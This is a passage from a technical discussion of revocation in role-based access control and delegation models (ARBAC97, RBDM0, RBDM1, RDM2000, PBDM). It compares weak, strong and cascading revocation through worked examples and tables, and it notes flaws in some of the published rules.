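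Rule 6, for grant-dependent revocation, does tie the revoker to the delegate by requiring that (u, r) equal prior(u′, r′). But it has the same fault in the lookup, and would authorize only one of the four grant-dependent revocations in the table, John's removal of Cathy.

Rule 7 agrees with the table if condition 2 looks up r instead of r′ and condition 3 tests (u, r) instead of (u″, r″). Rule 6 needs only the change from r′ to r in its lookup. Anyone implementing RDM2000 should make these corrections, but should first decide whether "grant-independent" means the path or the original members. If it means the original members, the last test in Rule 7 must instead check whether the revoker is an original user of the delegating role.

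### When the delegator is away

Suppose Charlie, a professor, delegates his role to Sandy, a secretary, for ten days and leaves for a conference. On the second day, Sandy starts changing students' grades.

Under RBDM0, Bob or any other professor can remove her at once. Under the delegator-only rule, she keeps the role until Charlie acts or the remaining eight days run out. In RDM2000, the delegation might not even expire. Barka and Sandhu concede in their RBDM1 paper that letting any original member revoke would reduce this risk.

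RBDM0's rule helps only if the role has a second original member, and many of the roles that people most need to delegate have only one. A department usually has one chairperson, for example, so if she is on leave, no original member remains to remove a professor who misuses the chairperson's permissions. RBDM0 also has no role hierarchy, so a dean's seniority gives him or her no power over the role.

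RDM2000's path rule has a similar gap. The number of people who can revoke a delegate's role equals the delegate's depth in the delegation tree. Mark is at depth 2, below Cathy and John, so John can revoke his role while Cathy is away. Cathy is at depth 1, so only John can revoke hers, as under the delegator-only rule, even though she can do more harm as project lead than Mark can.

An administrator can close both gaps. ARBAC97's can_revoke applies to all of UA, which in the delegation models includes the delegated members. An organization that ran ARBAC97 alongside one of those models could therefore let a security officer remove Sandy or Cathy, regardless of who delegated the role to them. The officer would have to be on duty and hear about the problem, and a fellow professor is more likely to notice the altered grades. But an organization is more likely to have an officer for every role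 than a fellow member in every role.

### When two members disagree

Now suppose that Charlie is in his office and thinks Sandy is doing good work, but Bob disagrees and removes her. Under RBDM0, Charlie can immediately delegate the role to her again, because the rule (professor, secretary) still holds and the model does not record Bob's decision. Bob can then remove her again, and this can continue indefinitely because the most recent action always takes effect and the model has no way to settle the dispute.

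Under the delegator-only rule, Bob cannot remove Charlie's delegate. This settles the conflict in Charlie's favour, though Barka and Sandhu describe it as eliminating the conflict. RBDM1 keeps a delegate in the role until every delegator has revoked, so a single delegator can keep Sandy there, however many colleagues object.

An objection can override a grant only if the system stores the objection. In *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues call a revocation resilient if it survives a later attempt to grant the same right. Deleting a grant is not resilient, since somebody else can issue it again. A negative authorization, which is a stored statement that a person may not have the right, is resilient because it remains in force until somebody withdraws it. Bob could even issue one against Sandy before anyone grants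 her the role.

The system then needs a policy for conflicts between a grant and a bar. If the bar always takes precedence, a single professor can veto every colleague's choice of delegate. Another policy gives precedence to whoever comes earlier in the delegation chain. This wouldn't settle a conflict between Bob and Charlie, because an administrator appointed both of them and neither is above the other. But if John removes Mark under the grant-independent rule, Cathy still has PL1 and can delegate PC1 to Mark again. John comes before Cathy in the chain, so a bar from him would override her new grant.

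Precedence by position can be slow to compute. Cramer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a person has access under it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from networks in which people receive the same right through many chains. With n people and chains of at most m steps, the time needed grows no faster than n^m. RDM2000's depth limits are small, and each membership has only one delegator, so the computation should be manageable there.

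A frozen role can also stop a delegate from regaining a role right after it is revoked. For ARBAC97, Sandhu and colleagues suggest a role called EF, for "engineering frozen", and a condition in every engineering assignment rule that the user must not be in EF. Putting Bob in EF blocks new engineering assignments while he finishes his existing work. RDM2000's delegation rules accept the same kind of condition, so the police could put Mark in a frozen role before revoking his delegated one. RBDM0's rules consist only of pairs of roles, so they can't include such a condition.

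Zhang and Ahn (2003), in *Constrained Role-Based Delegation*, add negative authorizations to RDM2000's language. A rule headed cannot_assign(u, r) blocks any delegation of role r to user u, and in their example an override rule gives this prohibition priority over the permission to delegate. They use such rules for general constraints, such as preventing one person from holding two conflicting roles, but a rule of the same form could block the delegation of PC1 to Mark. Under their inheritance rule, it would also keep him out of every role senior to PC1.

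Somebody outside the dispute, such as a security officer or a common superior, should have the authority to freeze or bar a user. If Bob and Charlie can each add and remove the bar, they will argue over the bar instead of the delegation.

### When a senior manager is not the delegator

In RBDM1's example, Frank is director, Alice is an original project lead and Bob is a production engineer. Alice delegates PL1 to Bob. Frank is senior to both of them and has all of PL1's permissions, but he cannot remove Bob from PL1 because he isn't the delegator.

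Yet RBDM1 would have let Frank make the same delegation, even though he cannot revoke Bob's membership in PL1 if Alice delegated it first. He can only ask a security officer to remove Alice from PL1 or Bob from production engineering, since either step would end the delegation. Both steps do more than the situation requires, because Alice would lose her own role as lead or Bob would lose his regular role.

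RBDM0's rule gives a more sensible result when applied to a hierarchy. Under RBDM1, original members of a senior role are also original members of the roles below it, so Frank would be an original member of PL1 and could remove Bob directly.

The path version of RDM2000 would not let Frank revoke Bob's delegation. Bob's path ends with Alice, who received PL1 from an administrator, so Frank isn't on it. In the police department, it is easy to mistake John's place in the delegation tree for his rank, because he is both the root and the most senior officer. Only the version based on original members gives Frank the power to revoke. ARBAC97 gives him that power only if somebody also puts him in an administrative role, because a director's regular role carries no authority over assignments.

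In *Context Dependent Revocation in Delegated XACML*, Rissanen and Seitz (2008) propose revocation rules for XACML, a standard language for writing access policies. They require that current administrators be able to revoke any policy they could have issued, no matter who issued it, and that former administrators be unable to revoke any policy, even their own. They reject issuer-only revocation because it meets neither requirement. If RBDM1 followed their rules, Frank could remove Bob, since Frank could have delegated PL1 to him, and Alice could no longer interfere with the project's roles after moving to another department.

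Their model also limits revocation to the revoker's own area. In one example, a policy gives engineers access to a printer and a web page, and Carol administers only printers. When Carol revokes the policy, the engineers lose access to the printer but keep access to the web page. None of the role-based models can do this, because they remove a membership as a whole. If a role combined permissions from several departments, a manager from one department would have to either leave the delegate in the role or take away the other departments' permissions too.

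### Emergencies and routine withdrawal

The delegator-only rule is better for routine withdrawal. Charlie knows what he asked Sandy to do and whether she has finished, but Bob may not. Removing her by mistake interrupts her work with no benefit, since there is ordinarily no harm to prevent.

In an emergency, though, every original member of the role, including members of senior roles, should be able to revoke, with an administrator as backup for roles that have only one original member. If Bob removes Sandy wrongly, she loses some time and Charlie can delegate to her again, but if nobody can remove her when she is altering grades, the damage may be permanent. The path rule is a poor substitute because it lets only one person revoke a first-step delegate and leaves out managers who didn't take part in the delegation. An organization should also check who its original members are before giving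 all of them this power, and that check becomes harder when software agents start further agents.

RDM2000 is designed to let the two rules operate together. Grant-dependent revocation applies by default, and the organization adds grant-independent revocation for the roles where misuse would do the most harm. The delegator should be told whenever somebody else removes a user from the delegated role. The police prototype notifies only the two users in a revocation, so if John removed Mark, it would notify them but not Cathy, who was relying on Mark's work and might learn of the removal only when the work stopped.

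Wrongly suspending a member would do less harm than wrongly removing one. Zhang and Ahn's extension includes a rule, cannot_activate, that lets a security officer stop a member from activating a role without revoking the membership. An organization could give original members this weaker power for emergencies and leave the final decision to the delegator or an administrator. Bob could suspend Sandy as soon as he saw the grades change, and Charlie could restore her access if the change had an innocent explanation. If it didn't, her membership and its place in the delegation record would still be intact for whoever had to work out what else to revoke.

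## Removing a membership when roles inherit from each other

Someone with full authority to revoke can remove Bob from a role and still leave him with all its permissions, because he may also have them through a more senior role. Whether this happens depends on which of his memberships UA records.

A user's membership in a role is explicit if UA records it and implicit if it follows from membership in a more senior role. Sandhu and colleagues point out that a user can have both kinds in the same role at once. For example, if Bob joined project 1 as an engineer (E1) and later became a production engineer (PE1), UA may contain both (Bob, E1) and (Bob, PE1). Bob is then an explicit member of E1 and, because PE1 is senior to E1, also an implicit one.

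Suppose Alice, a project security officer, now removes Bob from E1. The system deletes (Bob, E1), but Bob can still use every permission of E1 because he is still a member of PE1, which inherits them. If UA had contained only (Bob, PE1), there would have been nothing to delete.

### Weak revocation

ARBAC97 calls this operation weak revocation. It affects only explicit membership in a single role:

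1. Alice has one or more administrative roles active in a session and asks to remove Bob from role x.
2. If Bob is not an explicit member of x, nothing happens.
3. Otherwise, the system looks for a can_revoke rule that covers x and belongs to one of Alice's active administrative roles, or to a role junior to one of them.
4. If it finds one, it deletes (Bob, x) from UA. If not, nothing happens.

Sandhu and Bhamidipati (1999) apply this to four engineers in *Role-based administration of user-role assignment*. Alice's only administrative role is PSO1, whose range covers E1, PE1 and QE1. She weakly revokes each engineer from E1.

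| User | Explicit memberships before | Explicit memberships after | Still has E1's permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | E1 | None in project 1 | No |
| Cathy | PE1, QE1 | PE1, QE1 | Yes |
| Dave | E1, PE1, QE1, PL1 | PE1, QE1, PL1 | Yes |
| Eve | PL1, DIR | PL1, DIR | Yes |

Alice had the authority to revoke in all four cases, but only Bob lost any permissions. Sandhu and Bhamidipati implemented their model on the Oracle database system and describe Oracle's built-in revocation as similar to their weak revocation. Oracle made it easy to look up explicit memberships, but they had to write procedures that trace the role hierarchy to find implicit ones.

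### Strong revocation

Strong revocation is meant to get the user out of the role altogether, so it also removes the user from senior roles. ARBAC97 builds it from weak revocations:

1. Alice asks to strongly revoke Bob from role x.
2. The system finds every role of which Bob is an explicit member and that is either x or senior to x.
3. It tries to weakly revoke Bob from each of these roles, using Alice's active administrative roles.
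4. If every attempt succeeds, Bob loses all of these memberships. If any attempt fails, he loses none.

An administrator could get the same result with a series of weak revocations, but would first have to find the senior roles. Sandhu and colleagues illustrate strong revocation with four users who have the same names as before but different memberships. Alice, still only in PSO1, strongly revokes each of them from E1.

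| User | Memberships before | Roles outside Alice's range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | E1, PE1 | None | Loses both |
| Cathy | E1, PE1, QE1 | None | Loses all three |
| Dave | E1, PE1, QE1, PL1 | PL1 | Keeps all four |
| Eve | E1, PE1, QE1, PL1, DIR | PL1, DIR | Keeps all five |

Bob and Cathy lose all their project roles because Alice's range covers them. Dave keeps all his roles because he is also a project lead, and PL1 is just outside Alice's range. A department security officer could strongly revoke his membership. Eve is a director as well, so only a senior security officer could strongly revoke hers.

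Sandhu and Bhamidipati also give a version that checks all the ranges at once. It combines Alice's ranges that contain x, and revokes the membership only if the combined range includes x and every role senior to x that the user belongs to. If Alice had one range for E1 and PE1 and another for E1 and QE1, she could therefore still revoke Cathy. With the algorithm as written, three separate ranges, one for each role, would not work, although Sandhu and Bhamidipati say they would. Only one of the three contains E1, so the combined range would leave out PE1 and QE1, and Cathy's revocation would fail. The version built from weak revocations is better to implement because it checks each role separately and avoids this error.

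### All or nothing, or as much as possible

ARBAC97 also allows a partial version of strong revocation, which carries out the weak revocations that succeed and ignores the rest. Sandhu and Bhamidipati preferred the all-or-nothing version because it is cleaner.

In Dave's case, the partial version deletes his explicit memberships of E1, PE1 and QE1 but leaves his membership of PL1. PL1 inherits from all three, so Dave can still do everything he could do before. Alice might see three successful removals in the log and conclude that he is off the project.

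A partial strong revocation always leaves the user in x, because any role Alice failed to revoke is either x or senior to x. It may still remove other permissions. If Alice's range covered only E1 and PE1, the partial version would remove Cathy from production engineering but leave her in quality engineering. She would lose the permissions specific to PE1 but would still be an engineer on the project.

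The deletions can also matter later. Suppose a department security officer weakly revokes Dave from PL1 the next day. If Alice used the partial version, PL1 was his last role on the project, so he loses all access to the project. If she used the all-or-nothing version, his three other memberships are still in UA, and he goes back to being a production and quality engineer. With either version, the system should tell Alice that PL1 blocked the revocation, so that she can ask the department officer to remove Dave from that role.

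### What happens in the junior roles

Removing a user from a senior role can also end their membership in the roles below it. Sandhu and colleagues state the rule as Property 1. A user is an implicit member of role a because they are an explicit member of some role b that is senior to a. When the system removes the user from b, the implicit membership in a also ends, unless the user is still an explicit member of another role senior to a.

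If Bob's only project membership is (Bob, PE1), removing it also takes away his E1 permissions. The system doesn't have to delete anything else, because UA never contained his implicit membership in E1. If Cathy is an explicit member of PE1 and QE1, removing her from PE1 leaves her an implicit member of E1 through QE1.

Removing a user from a role leaves any explicit memberships in junior roles in place. If UA also contains (Bob, E1), Bob remains an engineer after Alice removes him from PE1. This is convenient for a demotion, but an officer who wants to remove him from the project has to strongly revoke him from E1, the most junior project role.

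### A frozen role for a gradual exit

An organization may want a person who loses one role to keep others for a while. In an example from Sandhu and colleagues, Bob is a member of PE1 and of ED, the role for all engineering staff. Charles, a senior security officer, revokes him from ED. If Bob has to leave the department at once, Charles should use strong revocation, which also removes him from PE1. With weak revocation, Bob stays in PE1 until a project security officer removes him.

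But weak revocation doesn't stop Bob from getting new engineering roles. The rule that lets Alice assign people to project 1 requires them to be members of ED, and implicit membership counts. Bob is still an implicit member of ED through PE1, so Alice could make him a quality engineer even after Charles revoked his membership.

The frozen role EF, which blocks new engineering assignments, closes this gap. Charles puts Bob in EF and weakly revokes him from ED. Bob keeps PE1 until a project officer removes him from it, and Property 1 then ends his implicit membership of ED.

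EF has to stay outside the engineering hierarchy. If it were junior to PE1, every production engineer would be an implicit member of EF, and the freeze would apply to all of them. Every engineering assignment rule also has to exclude members of EF. Otherwise, an officer could use a rule without that exclusion to give Bob a new role. Charles also needs a rule that lets him assign people to EF.

### Are the extra memberships redundant?

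Crampton and Loizou argue in *Administrative Scope* that the distinction between weak and strong revocation matters only if UA lists a user in both a senior role and a role junior to it. They consider the junior entry redundant because the system can derive it from the hierarchy. Their own model for administering roles, SARBAC, has a single revoke operation.

They are right if the officer names a role to which the user explicitly belongs. Without redundant entries, that user has no explicit membership in any role senior to it, so weak and strong revocation do the same thing. But the officer may name a role to which the user belongs only implicitly. In the weak-revocation example, Cathy was an explicit member of PE1 and QE1 but not of E1. Neither PE1 nor QE1 is senior to the other, so neither entry was redundant. Weakly revoking her from E1 did nothing, but strongly revoking her from it would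 have removed her from both PE1 and QE1.

Delegation also routinely creates such pairs, and in those cases the junior entry is needed. When a project lead delegates PL1 to Bob, a production engineer, Bob has PE1 from an administrator and PL1 from the lead. If the system deleted (Bob, PE1) as redundant, Bob would have no project role left when the delegation ended.

### Strong revocation of delegated roles in RDM2000

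RDM2000 adopts ARBAC97's upward meaning of strong revocation but applies it only to delegated memberships. In Zhang and colleagues' police example, suppose John has delegated both PL1 and his own role, DIR, to Cathy. If he weakly revokes her from PL1, she keeps all of PL1's permissions through DIR. If he strongly revokes her from PL1, she loses both roles. As in ARBAC97, the strong revocation may have no effect at all if the system can't remove her from one of the senior roles.

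A strong revocation in RDM2000 leaves an original membership in a senior role in place. Suppose Cathy delegates PC1 to Mark, and an administrator later makes him a project lead (PL1). A strong revocation from PC1 ends the delegation, but Mark still has PC1's permissions because PL1 inherits them. It makes sense that Cathy can't undo an administrator's appointment, but this means a strong revocation can succeed without ending the user's access to the role.

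The upward steps also need more authority than the first one. Zhang and colleagues define them as grant-independent revocations, even if the person who starts the operation uses the grant-dependent rule. By default, an organization has only the grant-dependent rule, so John could remove Cathy from PL1 and DIR with two weak revocations, because he delegated both roles to her, but he couldn't remove both with one strong revocation.

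Rule 9 authorizes the upward steps. Suppose user u″, acting in role r″, has strongly revoked user u from role r′, and r is a role senior to r′. The system may also remove u from r if u″ has the authority to perform a weak, noncascading, grant-independent revocation (WNIR) on r. But the rule's last condition, der_can_revokeGI(u″, r″, u, r′, WNIR), checks that authority for the junior role r′ when it should check for r.

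Suppose Cathy has delegated PC1 to Mark, and Deloris has since delegated PL1 to him. Cathy then strongly revokes Mark's membership in PC1. Even with the earlier corrections to Rule 7, her authority over PC1 satisfies Rule 9, so the system also ends Deloris's delegation of PL1, over which Cathy has no authority. Changing r′ to r in the last condition corrects this. Cathy's strong revocation would then fail, and she could only revoke PC1 weakly.

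### Strong revocation runs the other way in RBDM1

In RBDM1, Barka and Sandhu call a revocation "strong" if it extends down the role hierarchy. Their model has four kinds of membership, because each membership is either original or delegated and either explicit or implicit. When Alice, a project lead, delegates PL1 to Bob, he becomes an explicit delegated member of PL1 and an implicit delegated member of every role junior to it, including PE1, QE1 and E1. He remains an explicit original member of PE1 and an implicit original member of E1.

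When Alice revokes the delegation, Bob loses PL1 and his memberships in the roles junior to it. This has to mean only the delegated memberships, or he would also lose his original membership in PE1, his production engineer role. He therefore loses the permissions of PL1 and QE1 and keeps those of PE1 and E1. A weak revocation in ARBAC97 would have the same effect, because deleting (Bob, PL1) ends the implicit memberships that depended on it. An implementation should derive implicit memberships from the hierarchy rather than store them in UAD, because storing them would put (Bob, PE1) in both UAO and UAD, which the model forbids.

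The two meanings of "strong" give different results when the user also has a more senior role. Suppose Dan is an original member of E1 and has received PE1 and PL1 in separate delegations. The table shows what happens when someone with all the necessary authority revokes him from PE1.

| Type of revocation | Explicit memberships Dan loses | Explicit memberships Dan keeps | Can he still use PE1's permissions? |
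|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, in ARBAC97 and RDM2000 | PE1 | PL1, E1 | Yes, through PL1 |
| Strong, in ARBAC97 and RDM2000 | PE1, PL1 | E1 | No |
| Strong, in RBDM1 | PE1 | PL1, E1 | Yes, through PL1 |

An administrator who learned the word from ARBAC97 and then used RBDM1 could therefore believe that Dan had lost PE1's permissions when he still had all of them.

Barka and Sandhu describe weak revocation as removing a user's explicit membership in a role while leaving their implicit membership. They argue that this can't happen in RBDM1, because delegation is at the delegator's discretion and revoking it ends every related delegation. But their model also lets only the delegator revoke. Suppose Alice delegates PE1 to Dan, and Frank, the director, delegates PL1 to him. If Alice revokes her delegation, the revocation is weak, because she can't revoke Frank's and Dan keeps implicit membership in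 PE1 through PL1.

Revoking down the role hierarchy does make sense for permissions, because senior roles inherit permissions from junior ones, whereas members of a senior role are implicitly members of its junior roles. In PRA97, the part of ARBAC97 that covers permissions, strongly revoking a permission from PL1 therefore also removes it from every junior role that has it explicitly. If PL1 inherits the permission from E1, every engineer on the project loses it too. To avoid confusion, a system's documentation or interface should state the direction, for example "remove from this role and all senior roles".

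### Delegating selected permissions in PBDM

All these operations remove whole roles because people delegate whole roles. RDM2000 lets a member delegate part of a role, but only if a junior role contains the right permissions. The permission-based delegation model (PBDM), by Xinwen Zhang and colleagues, lets the delegator choose individual permissions and put them in a separate, temporary role.

In their example, John is a project leader (PL) who can change the schedule and confirm programs. He wants Jenny, a project member, to change the schedule and do the work of a programming engineer (PE), but not to confirm programs. He delegates in three steps:

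1. He creates a delegation role, D1.
2. He adds the permission to change the schedule and the role PE to D1.
3. He makes Jenny a member of D1.

D1 may be senior to a regular role such as PE, but no regular role may be senior to D1. If the quality engineer role were senior to D1, everyone in that role or any role above it would inherit the permissions that John meant for Jenny. The restriction also helps with revocation because Jenny can't remain in D1 through a senior regular role after John removes her.

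Each delegation role has exactly one owner, so PBDM, unlike RBDM1, has a record of the delegator. If another project leader also gives Jenny permission to change the schedule, that leader uses a different delegation role. John can then revoke his own delegation, but Jenny can still change the schedule through the other leader's role.

The basic version, PBDM0, gives John three ways to revoke. Suppose he has also added Scott, a production manager, to D1. John can remove Jenny from D1, which doesn't change Scott's access. He can remove the schedule permission from D1, so that both lose that permission but can still do the programming work. Or he can delete D1, which ends the delegation for both.

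In PBDM0, only John can do any of this, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that security administrators can't manage or even monitor his delegation role. Their next version, PBDM1, therefore divides each regular role in two. For example, PL keeps the permissions nobody may delegate, and a companion role, PL′, contains those that project leaders may delegate. Every project leader belongs to both.

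An administrator can then revoke the delegation by removing John from both roles or by moving the schedule permission from PL′ to PL. After the move, John can still change the schedule himself, but the permission has to be removed from his delegation role, which may contain only permissions he can delegate. Moving the permission is gentler than revocation in RBDM1, where a security officer can end a delegation early only by taking a regular role away from the delegator or the delegate. However, the move also stops every other project leader from delegating the permission.

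In PBDM2, a security administrator delegates permissions from one role to another, for example from project leaders to all quality engineers. The quality engineers receive them through a companion role outside the hierarchy, so the permissions don't pass to more senior roles. The administrator can remove permissions from the delegation role, delete the role, or make a permission undelegatable as in PBDM1. None of these can remove just one quality engineer from the delegation, because the delegation is to the whole role.

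PBDM also allows delegation in several steps. Jenny could create her own delegation role, D2, and put the schedule permission in it for a colleague. If John then removes that permission from D1 and Jenny has no other source for it, D2 must lose it too, because she can delegate only permissions she still has.

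## Removing what the delegate passed on

In PBDM, a delegate who loses a permission can no longer supply it to anyone else, so everyone further along the chain loses it too. The models that delegate whole roles don't all work this way. If John removes Cathy from the project lead role (PL1) in the police department, a cascading revocation also removes Mark and Lewis from the collaborator role (PC1) she gave them, and a noncascading one leaves them in it. ARBAC97 doesn't cascade revocations from one person to another, RBDM1 always does, and RDM2000 lets the person revoking choose.

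### Why an administrator's assignments outlast the administrator

Sandhu and colleagues start from systems in which people grant permissions at their own discretion. Suppose Alice and Charlie both give Bob the same permission. If Alice revokes her grant, Bob should keep the permission because Charlie's grant still stands. But if Charlie got the permission from Alice, perhaps her revocation should end Bob's access, or perhaps it should end only her direct grant, since Charlie made his own decision to trust Bob. Sandhu and colleagues avoid this question by denying that role assignment is discretionary.

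When Alice assigns Bob to a role in ARBAC97, she has administrative authority over the role, Bob meets the prerequisite condition, and the organization has some reason to want him there. Only the authority concerns Alice, so her departure is no reason to remove Bob. Her successor, Dorothy, can remove him when his work changes. A later change in Bob's eligibility doesn't undo the assignment either, because the condition applied only when Alice made it.

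The argument depends on Alice having acted for the organization. If she lost her administrative role because she had been giving her friends access, the argument doesn't justify keeping the assignments she made. ARBAC97 cannot identify them, because UA doesn't record who made each assignment. Dorothy would have to search a log or review every member of the roles in Alice's range. Other researchers have given cascades between administrators more attention. Koch (2002) discusses how to cascade the revocation of memberships when administration is decentralized, and compares several solutions.

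### Memberships that depend on the delegator

In a temporary delegation, the delegator stays involved in what the delegate does. In their framework paper, Barka and Sandhu say that delegators should keep their own permissions so that they can correct a delegate's mistakes and take over the task if the delegate suddenly loses the role. A delegator who leaves the role can no longer do either, which is a good reason to remove the delegate too. This reason does not apply in ARBAC97, where Dorothy inherits Alice's responsibilities.

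In Barka and Sandhu's chain from Alice to Bob to Charlie, a cascade removes both Bob and Charlie from the delegated role when Alice revokes Bob's membership, Alice loses her own, or Bob loses his supporting role.

The example needs two steps of delegation, which RBDM0 and RBDM1 don't allow. In RBDM1 a cascade therefore ends with Bob. It can start when a security officer removes Alice from the delegated role or when Bob loses his supporting role.

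RBDM0 has no cascades in its basic form. Barka and Sandhu discuss them only as a complication of extending the model, and call them "an awkward thing to deal with". Suppose Charlie, the professor who delegated his role to Sandy for ten days, leaves the university on the second day. Sandy keeps the role for the remaining eight days unless another professor removes her.

RDM2000 has no rule for a delegate who loses a supporting role, although Zhang and colleagues write that Mark should lose PC1 immediately if he moves to another division. The system checks his eligibility only when Cathy delegates the role to him. The revocation rules apply only after a request, a cascade, a strong revocation or an expiry, so a transfer doesn't trigger them. Mark keeps PC1 until someone with the authority to revoke it learns that he has moved and revokes it.

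The table compares what happens to a member when one of the other memberships behind the grant ends.

| Model | The person who granted the membership loses the role they used to grant it | The member loses the role that made them eligible |
|---|---|---|
| ARBAC97 | The member stays | The member stays, unless an officer uses strong revocation |
| RBDM0 | No rule, so the member stays until revocation or expiry | No rule, so the member stays until revocation or expiry |
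| RDM2000 | Depends on the type of revocation if the grantor was a delegate; unsettled if the grantor was an original member | No rule, so somebody has to revoke |
| RBDM1 | The member loses the role | The member loses the role |

Removing a delegate who loses a supporting role makes sense when that role is evidence of training or clearance that the delegated work requires. But the rule needs care in a role hierarchy. If an administrator promotes Bob from production engineer to a more senior role and deletes his old entry in UA, he is still implicitly a production engineer. A system that checked only for the explicit entry would end his delegation when he was promoted.

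### Three choices and eight schemes

RDM2000 offers eight types of revocation, which come from three independent choices: grant-dependent (D) or grant-independent (I), weak (W) or strong (S), and noncascading (N) or cascading (C). Zhang and colleagues combine the letters into codes that end in R for revocation, such as WNDR, the method that Deloris chose for Daniel's expiry. The choice between D and I determines whether John may act at all. The other two choices determine the result. Suppose he has delegated his own role, DIR, to Cathy after delegating PL1 to her, and now revokes her from PL1:

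| Type | Codes | Memberships removed | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, noncascading | WNDR, WNIR | Cathy's PL1 | 1 |
| Weak, cascading | WCDR, WCIR | Cathy's PL1, Mark's PC1, Lewis's PC1 | 3 |
| Strong, noncascading | SNDR, SNIR | Cathy's PL1 and DIR | 2 |
| Strong, cascading | SCDR, SCIR | Cathy's PL1 and DIR, Mark's PC1, Lewis's PC1 | 4 |

Without the extra delegation of DIR, the weak revocations have the same results. A noncascading revocation removes one membership from the tree, and a cascading revocation removes three. David keeps his role on project 2 in every case because he received it from John, not through Cathy.

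Strong cascading revocation removes less than its name implies. Zhang and colleagues define it as a strong noncascading revocation combined with a weak cascading one, so the cascade starts only from PL1, the role John named. If Cathy had used DIR to make another officer a collaborator on project 2, that officer would keep the collaborator role after Cathy lost DIR. John would need a separate cascading revocation of DIR to remove the officer.

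A cascade also reaches people whom John may have no authority to remove directly. Under the default grant-dependent rule, only Cathy can revoke Mark. But Rule 8, which authorizes the automatic removals, requires only that somebody has revoked an earlier membership on Mark's path with a cascade, so John needs no authority over Mark. Strong revocation, by contrast, needs authority for every senior role and may fail without it. The difference is sensible, because a cascade that stopped at the first person outside John's authority would leave some of Cathy's delegates in place.

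One request can also remove many people. If Cathy had delegated PC1 to 40 officers, John's cascading revocation would end 41 memberships. The police prototype shows directors and project leads the delegation tree on the same screen where they select a membership and a type of revocation, so John could at least see how many officers he was about to remove.

Whether John should cascade the revocation depends on why he is removing Cathy. If she is moving to another project and Mark and Lewis are still doing useful work, a noncascading revocation avoids interrupting them. If he suspects that she has been letting unsuitable people into the project, a cascade is safer. If he changes his mind after a noncascading revocation, he can still make further removals, but he can reverse a cascade only by delegating each role again and deciding anew how long it lasts and who may pass it on.

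### Filling the gap in the tree

A noncascading revocation of Cathy leaves what Zhang and colleagues call a "hole" in the tree. The entries for Mark and Lewis still name (Cathy, PL1) as the membership they came from:

- D2: ((Cathy, PL1), (Mark, PC1))
- D3: ((Cathy, PL1), (Lewis, PC1))

That membership no longer exists, so neither entry fits the definition of DLGT, which may link only current memberships. Mark would also be harder to remove than before John intervened, because only an administrator could do it. Cathy cannot revoke him because she can no longer activate PL1, and John cannot revoke him under the path rule because Mark's path no longer reaches John.

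Under the takeover that Zhang and colleagues suggest, the system would replace both entries:

- D2: ((John, DIR), (Mark, PC1))
- D3: ((John, DIR), (Lewis, PC1))

Mark and Lewis then have a delegator who can supervise and revoke them. John could have made these delegations himself, since the rule for PL1 also covers members of more senior roles. Anyone earlier on a delegation path could likewise have made the later delegations, because each person on the path can delegate only the role they are using or a junior one. But the takeover moves Mark and Lewis up to depth 1, as it did Maya, so the system should keep counting from their original depth.

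The idea has a precedent in databases. Negrello and Wainer, in *Revogação com Downgrade* ("revocation with downgrade"), describe a noncascading revocation that Bertino and colleagues proposed in 1997. The system identifies the grants that a cascading revocation would remove, then reissues them in the name of the person who revoked.

The revoker isn't always the best person to take over the removed delegate's delegations. Suppose the depth limit is 3, and Mark has delegated PC1 to another officer, Nina. John then uses his grant-independent authority to remove Mark without a cascade. Under Zhang and colleagues' proposal, John becomes Nina's delegator. Cathy, who brought Mark into the project and still leads it, can no longer revoke Nina.

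Reconnecting Nina to Cathy would keep her under the person who manages the work. *Delegation in the Role Graph Model* (Wang and Osborn, 2006) describes a similar procedure, "partial path revocation", which removes a delegate from the middle of a chain and links that person's delegator to the next delegate. Wang and Osborn also recommend it for shortening chains. In their view, people in the middle of a long chain usually don't want to do the task, or they would not have passed it on, so the system can remove them and keep the person doing the work. The procedure also gives everyone after the removed delegate one more permitted step of delegation, so it needs the same protection against growing chains as RDM2000's takeover.

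### When the original membership ends

Suppose John retires and a security officer removes him from DIR, the original membership at the root of the police tree. Zhang and colleagues leave open what should then happen to the memberships below his, and their existing rules don't settle it. Rule 8 starts a cascade only if somebody has chosen a cascading revocation, and ARBAC97 offers administrators weak and strong revocation but no cascading option. The officer cannot take over from John as Cathy's delegator either, because the officer acts in an administrative role and every entry in DLGT links memberships in regular roles. If the system leaves the tree unchanged, Cathy remains project lead with nobody above her. Unless her delegation is set to expire, she could stay there until an administrator noticed.

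RBDM1 uses cascading revocation, so Bob loses PL1 when a security officer removes Alice from it. Wang and Osborn's model does the same for longer chains. Removing a delegator from a regular role ends every delegation on the path that starts from that person, and deleting the role has a similar effect.

In the police tree, this rule would remove Cathy, Mark, Lewis and David on the day John retired. Project 1 would lose its delegated lead and two collaborators, and project 2 would lose one. Removing them would be reasonable if they were helping John with his own work. But Cathy is running a project that the department presumably still wants after he retires, so her position resembles an assignment in ARBAC97 more than a personal delegation from John.

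An organization could transfer the tree to John's successor, as Dorothy takes over from Alice in ARBAC97. The system would replace (John, DIR) in the first entry of each path with the successor's membership and leave the rest of the tree intact. The successor ought to approve each delegation, since they will be responsible for people they didn't choose. If the post is vacant, the system could suspend the delegations or allow a few days for somebody to adopt them, and then remove any that nobody had approved. If John is dismissed for misconduct, the revocation should cascade at once, because his judgment about whom to trust is in doubt.

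### When a delegate has two delegators

A cascade is harder to define when a membership has more than one source. In their RBDM1 paper, Barka and Sandhu first say that Bob stays in PL1 until both Alice and Dave have revoked their delegations.

The same paper later says that a delegate with several sponsors or several supporting roles depends on both the sponsor and the supporting role, and loses the membership if either is revoked. Read literally, this means that Bob would be removed if he lost either sponsor. He would then keep PL1 if Alice no longer wanted him there, but lose it if an officer removed Alice from PL1, even though Dave's position had not changed in either case.

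The two statements fit together if the second applies to each delegation separately. Bob would be a delegated member of PL1 as long as at least one delegation to him met all of these conditions:

1. Its delegator has not revoked it.
2. It has not expired.
3. Its delegator still belongs to the role that authorized it.
4. Bob still has the supporting role that made him eligible for it.

Removing Alice would end her delegation but not Dave's. If Bob lost the production engineer role, both delegations would end if he had qualified for both through that role, but Dave's would survive if Bob had qualified for it as a quality engineer. Barka and Sandhu probably meant something like this, but the literal reading gives a different result, so anyone implementing RBDM1 has to choose between them.

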